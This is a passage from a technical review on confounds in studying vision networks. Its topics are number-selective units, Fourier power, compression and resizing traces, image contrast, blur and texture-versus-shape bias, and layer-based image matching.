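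The remedy is to select units and their preferred numbers using one set of images and plot the tuning curves using another, as with Saxe and colleagues' localisers for brain regions.

Nasr and colleagues used new images in a matching task. They fed the activations of the selected units to a small second network and trained it to detect whether two displays had the same number of dots. It was correct on 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so the selected units carried information about number that went beyond the original 336 images.

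The success of the second network doesn't show that any single unit represented number. Taking logarithms of the formula for equal-sized circles gives

$$\log n = 2\log P - \log A - \log 4\pi$$

A trained readout could therefore estimate the number of dots by combining units that respond to edge length with units that respond to area. To test whether the number-selective units mattered, one would have to give the second network the same number of randomly chosen units and compare the results.

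### Two interpretations of untrained networks

Zhang and Wu took number-selective units in an untrained network as a reason to distrust the analysis, while a group at KAIST, a university in South Korea, considered them a discovery. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the filter weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which destroys the learned filters but keeps the same weights. They reported units tuned to number in the shuffled network. Kim, Jang and colleagues published the full study in 2021. According to KAIST's summary, the study concluded that innate cognitive functions can arise from the statistics of feedforward wiring without any learning. This would help explain why newborn animals can tell quantities apart.

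If an effect appears in an untrained network, it doesn't require training. The effect may still be noise, a simple image statistic that passes through random filters, or a computation that the architecture performs on its own.

Later evidence makes noise an unlikely explanation. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 20 untrained and 20 trained AlexNets in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. They still used the original kind of criterion, without correcting for the number of units, and found that 7.7% of units in the untrained networks and 5.7% in the trained ones were number-selective. But they also trained a linear classifier to choose the display with more dots from the activations of 256 selected units. It was right 84.5% of the time with untrained networks and 85.4% with trained ones, which would not be possible if the units had been selected only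 for their noise.

Kim and colleagues traced the tuned units to simpler ones whose responses only rise or only fall as dots are added. The example below uses invented numbers to show how two such inputs can produce a preference for an intermediate number of dots. Each tuned unit adds its weighted inputs, subtracts 13 and applies a ReLU.

| | 1 dot | 4 dots | 16 dots | 30 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
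| Rising input | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Falling input | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Rising + 2 × falling | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 × rising + falling | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Different combinations of weights give different preferred numbers, and random weights will include many such combinations. Nasr and colleagues found very few units in their network whose responses rose or fell with number, and silencing them made little difference. But they searched only among units that had passed the test for number selectivity, so they would have missed any whose responses differed between stimulus sets.

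If tuned units can arise this way, their selectivity depends on what drives the rising inputs. A unit that combines inputs driven by an image statistic will respond most strongly to a particular value of that statistic, and will appear to be tuned to a particular number of dots whenever the statistic varies with number.

### A Fourier statistic that follows number

Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, identified an image statistic that closely tracks the number of dots. They call it aggregate Fourier power, but it is the sum of the unsquared amplitudes of an image's wave patterns. Summing the squared amplitudes would instead give image contrast, which depends on total dot area, whereas the unsquared sum hardly depends on dot size.

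Doubling a dot's radius quadruples its area and the amplitude of its coarsest wave patterns. It also halves the width of the dot's spectrum in both directions, leaving a quarter as many patterns, so the summed amplitude stays the same. When several dots lie at unrelated positions, their wave patterns partly reinforce and partly cancel each other, so the sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of dots. Paul and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.47, which means that quadrupling the number of dots nearly doubles the sum, whatever their size. Spacing has only a slight effect.

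Paul and colleagues summed amplitudes only up to the first dip in the spectrum, whose position depends on dot size. This step deserves caution because a brain or network with a fixed set of filters has no obvious way to adjust its cut-off to dot size. Paul and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several ways the visual system might achieve a similar result.

They then measured brain activity while people viewed displays with constant total area, constant dot size, constant total edge length or tightly grouped dots. Responses in V1 to V3 rose with number, but Fourier power predicted them slightly better than number did. In areas beyond the early visual cortex, responses peaked at particular numbers, and number predicted them slightly better than Fourier power did. Both differences were consistent but small. The median difference in variance explained was about half a percentage point in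 V1 to V3 and one percentage point in the areas beyond.

For artificial networks, the evidence is only a resemblance between curves. Paul and colleagues examined 16 published response curves, eight from the untrained network of Kim and colleagues and eight from an earlier network trained to reconstruct its input. The curves correlated better with Fourier power than with the logarithm of number. But a quadratic curve fitted just as well, and the comparison did not include tuned units.

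*A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* (Park and Huber, 2022) proposes a mechanism with simpler parts. The network applies centre-surround filters, which respond to a spot that is lighter or darker than its surroundings, and then divides each response by the activity around it. Its output is sensitive to number and much less sensitive to the size and spacing of dots. Suppose a large dot produces a total filter response of 16 and a small dot 4, and the network divides each total by itself plus 1. The results are 0.94 and 0.80, so the large dot's response is now 18% larger than the small dot's, down from four times as large. Each dot therefore contributes almost the same amount, and the sum approximates a count.

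Two small dots close enough to share one neighbourhood give a result of 8/9, or 0.89, instead of the 1.60 they would give if far apart. People likewise see fewer dots when the dots are crowded.

### Confound or mechanism

Fourier power follows number so closely that it could be a confound, but a brain or network could also use it to estimate number, just as it could use oriented filters to tell scene categories apart. It is a confound if a unit responds only to Fourier power and so appears to respond to number in displays where the two vary together. If the network instead uses Fourier power to compute an estimate of number that stays accurate when the two don't vary together, Fourier power is part of the mechanism.

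Displays in which number and Fourier power agree can't settle the matter, but several changes would separate them.

| Change to the display | Number of objects | Fourier power |
|---|---|---|
| Double the dots' difference in shade from the background | Same | Doubles |
| Replace circles with triangles | Same | Rises |
| Join pairs of dots with bars | Falls | Rises |
| Scramble the phases | No dots remain | Same |

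The first change produces the largest error. The sum grows as the number of dots to the power 0.47, so doubling the sum is equivalent to showing 4.4 times as many dots. A unit that followed Fourier power alone would respond the same way to 4 high-contrast dots as to about 17 fainter ones.

People's estimates of the number of dots barely change with the dots' contrast until the dots become hard to see, so human vision can't be using the raw sum of Fourier power. Paul and colleagues point out that dividing the sum by the average contrast of the dots would remove its dependence on contrast. But people also see fewer objects when bars connect pairs of dots than when the same bars and dots are rotated apart. Fourier power is the same in both cases, so some process that separates objects from one another must also contribute.

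Fourier power may still be an early stage of the computation. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (2025) reports that after people had adapted to a larger number of dots, activity in V1 and later areas rose less steeply with number, and that the reduction grew along the visual hierarchy. This would be expected if perceived number depended on the early signal, but the areas might instead have adapted to Fourier power, which also increases with the number of dots.

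Errors caused by dot size or spacing do not by themselves rule out a sense of number. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (2020), Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues gave people and networks the same comparison task and measured the influence of non-numerical features instead of trying to eliminate it. According to their 2019 preprint, *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, number was the main influence on people's and networks' choices, but other visual features also had a significant effect on both. A network that ignored dot size completely would be less like a person than one that made the errors people make.

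Researchers have begun to check the Fourier statistic as they would brightness or image contrast. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026) reports recordings from a visual area of the pigeon brain and calculates the statistic for its own displays.

### From dots to objects and scenes

Simple image statistics, such as total edges or Fourier power, track the number of objects unusually well when the images are dots on a plain background. They are a poor guide to number in photographs, where one tree can contribute more edges than ten apples. Realistic images can therefore show whether the untrained networks had been responding to number or only to something correlated with it in dot displays.

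Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) made this comparison in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, using computer-generated scenes that looked like photographs. In networks trained to recognise objects, patterns of activity across many units carried information about number that held for different objects and backgrounds. Activity in untrained networks did not carry such information, and appeared to reflect low-level summaries of the scene. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) had found a similar difference between trained and untrained versions of AlexNet. The untrained networks' success with dots therefore did not extend to realistic scenes, and Fourier power or a similar image property is a more plausible explanation for it than an innate sense of number.

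In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) rendered pictures of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts. They trained one network to name the objects, another to report how many there were, and a third to do both, then tested all three on 16,000 images. The images included new objects and objects that did not get smaller as their number rose.

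| Network trained on | Number-selective units | Average F1 score for number |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 147 (0.39%) | Not trained on number |
| Number | 19 (0.05%) | 0.57 |
| Objects and number | 71 (0.19%) | 0.59 |

With 16 possible answers, guessing would score about 0.06. The networks trained on number therefore did well with almost no number-selective units, while the network with the most such units contained little information about number in any layer. Brandes and colleagues conclude that networks represent number through patterns across many units. Their results fit that conclusion, but the near-absence of selective units is weaker evidence for it than it seems. They applied the same three-part criterion to a very large number of images, and every percentage in the table is below the 1% that would pass by chance if neither number nor type of image had any effect. Many units may have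 responded strongly to number but failed the criterion because their responses also differed slightly between types of image.

Brandes and colleagues report that, in Chapalain's study, units that passed the selectivity test with dot displays identified number in realistic images no better than chance. Leaving these units out improved the readout of number from the rest of an object-trained network. A unit's selectivity for number in dot displays is evidently a poor guide to its role with other images.

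The two studies disagree about whether learning to recognise objects is enough. Brandes and colleagues suggest that their test was harder than Chapalain and colleagues' because it used 16 closely spaced numbers rather than six widely spaced ones. Their object network had also learned only ten kinds of object, so its features may have been less varied.

Cho and colleagues found that training helped even with dots when number conflicted with another quantity. They showed pairs of displays with black and white dots and trained a classifier to pick the one with the higher proportion of white. In some pairs, that display had fewer white dots, such as 3 of 4 compared with 5 of 10. On these conflicting pairs, the classifier scored 49.9% with untrained AlexNets, no better than guessing, and 60.6% with trained ones. Across 12 architectures, training on photographs made the activity patterns for number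 and proportion more distinct. So did training without labels and training on synthetic images with varied geometric patterns. Training with shuffled labels made the activity patterns less distinct than in untrained networks.

Even the trained AlexNets scored 18 points lower on conflicting pairs than on pairs in which count and proportion agreed, so the number of white dots still influenced their answers. Scores on conflicting pairs can also mislead when reported alone. AlexNets trained on pure noise scored 72.5% on these pairs, well above the networks trained on photographs, but they scored only 52.3% on agreeing pairs, compared with 78.9% for the photograph-trained networks.

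## Which image statistics are low-level for a deep network

The usual list of low-level statistics (luminance, image contrast and spatial frequency) comes from research on human and animal vision. Few researchers had thought to control Fourier power in dot displays, because it isn't on that list. A deep network learns its filters from image files, so it may respond to properties that people hardly notice.

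### What reaches the first layer

A network receives stored pixel values instead of light, usually after preprocessing. Software resizes or crops the image to a fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels, and scales the values to run from 0 to 1. It then normalises the colour channels, which for most networks trained on ImageNet means subtracting 0.485 from red, 0.456 from green and 0.406 from blue, and dividing the results by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225.

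Because the divisors are similar, the three channels reach the network on nearly the same scale. Luminance, which reflects the sensitivity of the human eye, gives green about ten times the weight of blue. The three patches below have equal luminance on a standard screen but give a network very different inputs.

| Patch | Stored red, green, blue | Average stored value | Values after normalisation |
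|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 2.25, −2.04, −1.80 |
| Green | 0, 0.58, 0 | 0.19 | −2.12, 0.55, −1.80 |
| Grey | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.42 |

Many convolutional networks also surround the normalised image with zeros so that their filters can reach its edges. Zero corresponds to the average colour of ImageNet photographs, a slightly warm grey. A white background therefore creates a strong false edge around the frame, while a mid-grey background creates almost none.

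The spatial frequency of a pattern depends on viewing distance for people, but only on the number of pixels per stripe for a network. Halving a photograph's width and height in pixels therefore removes its finest detail and doubles the spatial frequency of the rest.

### Filtered photographs that people still recognise

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tested whether networks depend on parts of the Fourier spectrum that people don't need. They made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. For the low-pass version, they kept only wave patterns of up to 11 cycles per image, about 37% of the total. For the other, they removed a random 10% of the patterns, the same ones from every image. They trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested each trained network on all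 versions.

| Trained on | Error on intact images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass images | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered images | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on intact images made more than four times as many errors when fine detail was missing. Lost information can't explain most of this, because the network trained on low-pass images had only 7.1% error on the same pictures. The first network had learned to depend on detail that the task hardly requires. A 92-layer network gave similar results.

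The size of the effect depended on the task. Jo and Bengio filtered photographs of house numbers much more harshly, keeping only about 6% of the wave patterns, yet the error of a network trained on intact images rose only from 1.9% to 8.3%. Digits are apparently easier to recognise from coarse patterns than animals and vehicles are.

Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. The table supports only the narrower conclusion that these networks relied partly on fine detail, since a network could use both detail and abstract concepts. Jo and Bengio printed sample images to show that the objects remained recognisable to people, but did not measure human accuracy. A filter with a sharp cut-off adds faint ripples beside strong edges, so the networks may have responded to the ripples as well as to the missing detail.

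*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) extended the method with a high-pass version, which keeps only the fine detail. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) extended it with artificial images, including two classes that differed in how many frequency bands they contained. Networks learned to tell these two classes apart, though people hardly could.

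### Traces of compression and resizing

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores their fine detail only approximately. People rarely notice the result at high quality settings. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) investigated in *Fake or JPEG?* whether networks that detect AI-generated images rely on traces of this compression. In GenImage, a large collection for training such detectors, the real photographs are JPEG files, mostly at a quality setting of 96, and the generated images are saved in a lossless format.

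When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated images, the detectors tended to classify them as real. This could have been because compression erased traces of the generator, so they also compressed real photographs of faces, which had no such traces and had not been compressed before. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real, compared with 94.8% after compression at a quality setting of 95 and 100% at a setting of 60.

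Image size was another cue. Each generator produces images of one size, while photographs vary in size, and resizing everything to 224 pixels smooths large images more than small ones. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images in their training set. Grommelt and colleagues matched compression and size across the two classes, which cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000 but raised average accuracy across generators from 71.7% to 82.7%. Without the compression and size cues, the detectors had evidently learned more about the generated images themselves.

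*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) likewise warns that this difference in file formats can distort a detector's results. But a detector's training rewards it for using any difference between the two sources. A network trained to recognize objects gains less from learning about compression, so the detector results alone don't show that the problem affects ordinary networks.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 general-purpose networks without retraining them. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's output to identify which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone. Chance accuracy was 17%. The classifier's accuracy could exceed 80% for networks trained on images paired with text, and was generally lowest for those trained on images alone, without labels. Traces of image processing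 also affected object recognition accuracy, which could rise or fall depending on whether images with the same processing belonged to the same category.

### Telling datasets apart

Many contrast designs take their image sets from different collections, which can differ in far more than compression. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained networks to identify which of three web collections (YFCC, CC or DataComp) an image came from. They then removed most of the information from the images and trained new classifiers on what remained. Chance accuracy was 33%.

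| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Coarse patterns only, in grey | 70.4% |
| One-sentence description | 63.8% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

Networks identified which collection an image came from almost as accurately from fine detail alone, or from coarse patterns alone, as from the full image, although the two filtered versions had no spatial frequencies in common. The collections therefore differ in several ways, and a network could still use the others if one were equated. Average colour helped mainly because YFCC's photographs are darker.

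Zeng and colleagues concluded that differences in content were important and that low-level traces probably mattered less. As part of their evidence, they passed each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images and should remove many such traces. Accuracy fell only to 77.4%.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that traces of resizing explain most of the accuracy. They gave similar classifiers meaningless textures at two sizes, 100 and 640 pixels across. Images near the smaller size are most common in DataComp, and those near the larger size in CC. One network assigned 81% of the small textures to DataComp and 51% of the large ones to CC. When they shrank every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, the network's accuracy on real images fell from 84% to 71%.

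The texture experiment is convincing, because the textures had no content that could reveal a source. The resizing experiment is weaker, since shrinking an image also deletes fine detail that belongs to the scene. Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the images by their DINOv2 features, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. This does not establish that the collections differ little in content, as they infer, because grouping follows the largest differences between images, such as people versus landscapes, and these need not be the differences that separate the collections. The 63.8% accuracy from written descriptions is more direct evidence that content differs too.

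### How a source cue imitates selectivity

Suppose a researcher takes images of faces from a collection of JPEG files and images of tools from a collection of losslessly saved files. A unit responds to JPEG artifacts regardless of what the image shows.

| | Lossless files | JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 4 | 7 |
| Faces | 4 | 7 |

A unit that responds to JPEG compression, and not to what an image shows, can appear to prefer faces if a researcher tests it only with JPEG faces and lossless tools. These are two of the four combinations of object and file format. If the unit's mean response is 3 higher for the faces, and its responses have a standard deviation of 3 within each set, its d-prime for faces is 1. Saving the lossless tools as JPEGs would add a third combination and remove the apparent preference.

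A series graded from computer-generated noise to photographs can be confounded by compression and resizing. The program creates the noise at its final size, without compression, while the photograph usually contains traces of both processes. Each step towards the photograph adds more of these traces, so a unit that responds to them would respond more strongly at each step, even if mean intensity, contrast and spectrum stayed constant.

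The safest remedy is to start with uncompressed originals of similar size and put every image through the same steps. If only JPEGs are available, it helps to take both categories from the same collection. Compressing all the images equally at the end is less reliable because, as Grommelt and colleagues point out, compressing a JPEG again does not have the same result as compressing a lossless file for the first time.

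### Responses to image contrast

Image contrast is on the list for human vision, and it matters to networks too, though not to all of them equally. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, showed eight networks 50,000 ImageNet photographs at eleven levels of image contrast. To reduce a photograph $I$ to $c$ per cent of its original contrast, they used

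$$I_c(x,y) = \frac{c}{100}\,I(x,y) + \frac{1 - c/100}{2}$$

Reducing contrast by pulling every pixel towards mid-grey (0.5) usually changes mean intensity as well. For example, moving pixels of 0.2 and 0.4 halfway to mid-grey changes them to 0.35 and 0.45. Their image contrast falls from 0.1 to 0.05, but their mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

Inception-V3 and three versions of VGG kept most of their accuracy down to 40% contrast, as people do. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets lost accuracy much sooner. To find out why, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner measured how often the most active channel at each position stayed the same when image contrast changed.

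| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In the four networks that tolerated low contrast, the score was lowest in the last layer before the first max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. It was highest in the fifth layer. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner suggest that the layer before pooling absorbs changes in contrast before they reach later layers. The scores are consistent with this, but these networks also differ from the other four in other ways, and nobody altered that layer to see whether the tolerance disappeared.

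A high score also doesn't mean that activations are independent of image contrast. If two channels respond with 6 and 4 at full contrast and with 3 and 2 at half contrast, the same channel responds more strongly both times, even though both activations have halved. A contrast design compares the activations themselves, so image contrast could still confound it in a layer with a score near 1.

Networks may also differ in how their responses scale with the size of a change. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested for Weber's law, under which the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the starting level. Among networks trained on ImageNet, convolutional networks commonly followed the law, but none of the vision transformers did. Steps in a graded series that are equal for one network may therefore be unequal for another.

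### Units that prefer blur

Many ImageNet photographs show an animal in focus against a blurred background, so blur is a useful cue to where the animal is. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair (2019) looked for units in AlexNet that respond to blur by showing the network 362 simple bright shapes at seven levels of blur. They treated each of the 256 channels in the second layer as a unit. Of these units, 62% responded most to a sharp shape, 28% to an intermediate level of blur and 10% to the strongest blur.

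The 10% figure shows how easily such a test can mislead. Entezari and Bair recorded activations before rectification, so they could be negative. One unit responded negatively to every shape at every blur level except the strongest, where its responses were close to zero. These were its highest responses only because the shapes had almost vanished. Its responses to photographs showed that it preferred a boundary between a greenish and a reddish area.

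To exclude such cases, Entezari and Bair required a unit's average response at its preferred, intermediate level of blur to exceed its averages for both sharp and extremely blurred shapes. In the second layer, 28 units met this criterion. Only seven met a stricter one, which required that average to exceed every individual response to a sharp or extremely blurred shape.

Entezari and Bair also searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that activated each unit most. Some units preferred out-of-focus areas. Others responded to a border with fine texture on one side and blur on the other. Entezari and Bair judged by eye that this was the main preference of 36 of the 256 units. The test with shapes missed many of these border units because blurring the whole image removes the difference between the two sides.

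A unit of this kind could appear selective for animals if the animal photographs had blurred backgrounds and the comparison photographs were sharp throughout. Matching the amplitude spectrum would equate the total amount of fine detail but not its location.

### Texture against shape

Texture is the best-known property that networks and people appear to weigh differently. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of them by a method that matches the Gram matrices of a texture image while preserving the layout of an object photograph. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The shape-bias score is

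$$B = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Other answers don't count. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9% and ResNet-50 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Its score rose to 81%, which shows that the preference for texture does not come from the architecture alone.

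The shape-bias score doesn't measure how many images a network recognises. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20% right. When they stored the numbers inside ResNets with less and less precision, accuracy fell but the shape-bias score rose.

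Some of the human preference for shape in cue-conflict images may reflect textures that people couldn't identify. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the texture in these images, their agreement was only 0.29, compared with 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note that the added textures also contain colour and pieces of shape, and cover the background as well as the object. Instead of setting two properties against each other, they suppressed one at a time by smoothing away texture, removing colour, or cutting the image into tiles and shuffling them. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

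| | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks depend mainly on local shape, because shuffling small tiles reduced performance the most. But the false borders between shuffled tiles may affect a network with basic training more than they affect people. The smoothing was also milder, since it left about half of the high-frequency energy. Comparing observers on the same image change is more reliable than comparing different changes, and the basic ResNet-50's performance fell much more than people's did under every change.

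A cue-conflict test shows which of two properties a network classifies by when they indicate different classes, while suppression shows how well it performs without one of them. A network could classify by texture when cues conflict and still recognise most objects after smoothing suppresses the texture.

Models tested in 2025 and 2026 vary widely on the cue-conflict test. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in all three versions of DINOv2 but in only one of three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a shift towards shape on a similar test after training with language. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based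 AI vision* (2025) reports a comparable shift after training that imitated the development of human eyesight.

The shape-bias score of a model that answers questions about images depends on how the question is worded. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that different prompts moved the score from 49% to 72%.

Older kinds of network still favour texture in some of the newest tests. *Position*, a 2026 paper on texture bias, used simple, tightly controlled images and found that standard convolutional networks favoured texture over global shape when the two conflicted. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes networks favouring texture more than people do in images of three-dimensional objects seen from many angles.

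Kim and colleagues propose a replacement test that presents shape and texture in separate images and measures how highly a network ranks the correct label for each. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture bias of 0.49 on this test, close to an even split, compared with 0.77 on the original test. All the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models score higher for shape than for texture. Because the two properties never appear in the same image, the test doesn't show which would determine a network's response if they conflicted. For a contrast design, the separate measurements are more useful than the ratio, because a difference in texture between image sets can confound the result even if the network responds more strongly to shape.

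### The human list and the network list

No fixed list of low-level statistics can be complete, because what a network uses depends on its training images. A researcher can also define "low-level" by what the network's early layers compute. The last column below shows whether SHINE and its successors aim to equate each property. A property marked "No" may still change when they alter the spectrum or histogram.

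| Statistic | Does human vision use it? | Do networks use it? | Do standard matching tools equate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean intensity | Yes, as luminance | Yes, as the stored value in each colour channel | Yes, if the software works on stored values |
| Image contrast | Yes, but recognition survives large reductions | Yes; tolerance varies between networks | Yes |
| Amplitude spectrum | Yes | Yes, including fine detail that people can do without | Yes |
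| Colour | Yes, but people name objects almost as well in grey | Yes; removing it usually costs networks slightly more | Partly, one channel at a time |
| Location of blur | Yes, for example to judge depth | Yes, in some AlexNet units | No |
| Local texture | Yes, but shape usually prevails in a conflict | Yes; it often prevails in older convolutional networks | No, apart from its spectrum |
| Compression traces | Hardly, at high quality | Yes | No |
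| Traces of original image size | Hardly | Yes | No; resizing all images to one size leaves them |

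## Matching images by a network's own layers

Researchers can call a property low-level if the network's early layers represent it, and compare images by their activations in those layers, rather than use a fixed list of low-level statistics. If filters in those layers respond to compression traces or the location of blur, the comparison covers these properties even if the researcher never thought of them.

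"Represent" needs a narrow meaning here. A network's early activations contain almost all the information in a photograph, including what is needed to recognise its objects, so under a broad meaning every property would be low-level. The definition becomes useful once the researcher chooses a specific measurement, such as the average activation of each channel, and counts only the properties it captures as low-level.

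### Triplets that separate early from late similarity

*What Makes a Face Look Like a Hat* (Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the similarity of two images in an early layer affects people's judgements independently of their similarity in a late layer. This is hard to test with ordinary photographs because two pictures of faces, for example, are usually similar in both layers. The researchers measured similarity in each layer as the correlation between the two images' activations.

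Their stimuli were triplets, each with a root image and two others, $I_1$ and $I_2$. If $F(I)$ is the list of activations that image $I$ produces in a layer, and $C$ is the Pearson correlation between two such lists, then

$$D_{\text{high}} = C\big(F_{\text{high}}(I_{\text{root}}), F_{\text{high}}(I_1)\big) - C\big(F_{\text{high}}(I_{\text{root}}), F_{\text{high}}(I_2)\big)$$

$$D_{\text{low}} = C\big(F_{\text{low}}(I_{\text{root}}), F_{\text{low}}(I_1)\big) - C\big(F_{\text{low}}(I_{\text{root}}), F_{\text{low}}(I_2)\big)$$

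A positive value means that $I_1$ is more similar to the root. Suppose the root is a face, $I_1$ is a round hat and $I_2$ is a face in profile. If the late-layer correlations with the root are 0.2 for the hat and 0.6 for the profile, $D_{\text{high}}$ is −0.4. If the early-layer correlations are 0.5 and 0.1, $D_{\text{low}}$ is 0.4, so which image is more similar to the root depends on the layer.

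The late layer was FC3, the last layer of VGG-16, which gives one score for each ImageNet class. The early layer was Pool3, which follows the seventh of 13 convolutional layers. Its receptive fields are 44 pixels wide, so "low-level" here includes small shapes as well as edges and colours.

To find suitable triplets in the Things collection of object photographs, the researchers sorted candidates into bins. They calculated the standard deviation of the correlations between images in each layer, $S_{\text{high}}$ and $S_{\text{low}}$. A triplet belongs in the bin numbered $b_{\text{low}}, b_{\text{high}}$ if

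$$|D_{\text{high}}| = b_{\text{high}} S_{\text{high}} \pm \epsilon \qquad\qquad D_{\text{low}} = \pm\, b_{\text{low}} S_{\text{low}} \pm \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is half the width of a bin. With $S_{\text{high}}$ at 0.1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.02, for example, a triplet in the third late-layer bin has a $D_{\text{high}}$ between 0.28 and 0.32 in size. Filling every bin combines large and small early differences with large and small late ones.

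The signs of $D_{\text{high}}$ and $D_{\text{low}}$ still tend to agree, since an image that is closer to the root in the late layer is usually closer in the early layer too. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues therefore gave $D_{\text{low}}$ an equal chance of being positive or negative. Anyone who reuses the method should check how the code does this. The published pseudocode picks a sign at random for each candidate and rejects the candidate if its $D_{\text{low}}$ has the other sign. If 800 candidates had agreeing signs and 200 had opposite signs, this would leave about 400 and 100, the same ratio. Taking equal numbers of both kinds would remove the tendency to agree. In the finished set, the correlation between $D_{\text{high}}$ and $D_{\text{low}}$ was only 0.13, so the two measures shared less than 2% of their variance.

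### How early similarity affected people's choices

Seventeen people each completed 300 trials. In each trial, they looked at the root image for two seconds, then had 750 milliseconds to choose which of the two other images was more similar to it. VGG-16's early-layer and late-layer similarity both predicted their choices. The late-layer effect was 34.2 times its standard error, and the early-layer effect was 11.0 times. These ratios may be too high, because the statistical model let participants differ in their tendency to choose left or right but not in how strongly similarity influenced them.

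The early-layer result also depended on which late layer the researchers used. When they replaced FC3 with FC1, two layers earlier, the effect of Pool3 fell from 11.0 to 2.8 standard errors. Much of the apparent influence of low-level similarity may therefore have come from information that is present in FC1 but lost by FC3.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues repeated the analysis with CORnet-S, a network whose four blocks are meant to correspond to V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Similarity in its late layers predicted people's choices, but similarity in its early layers did not. They suggest that VGG-16 did better because its Pool3 layer better predicts recordings from V2.

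The comparison is unfair to CORnet-S because the researchers chose the images using VGG-16 alone, a weakness they acknowledge. This selection ensured that early-layer differences in VGG-16 covered a wide range and had little correlation with late-layer differences. In CORnet-S, the early-layer differences might have covered a narrow range or closely followed the late-layer ones, and either could have hidden an effect. A fair test would add a second set of triplets chosen with CORnet-S and compare both networks on both sets.

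A researcher could use the same selection method to build a two-by-two factorial design entirely from unedited photographs, choosing images that are similar or dissimilar to a root image in the early layer and similar or dissimilar to it in the late layer. But correlation ignores the overall strength of the activations. If one image produced exactly twice the activation of another throughout Pool3, their correlation would be 1, yet a later unit might respond twice as strongly to the first. The researcher would also need to match the average activation.

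### Synthesising images with chosen similarities

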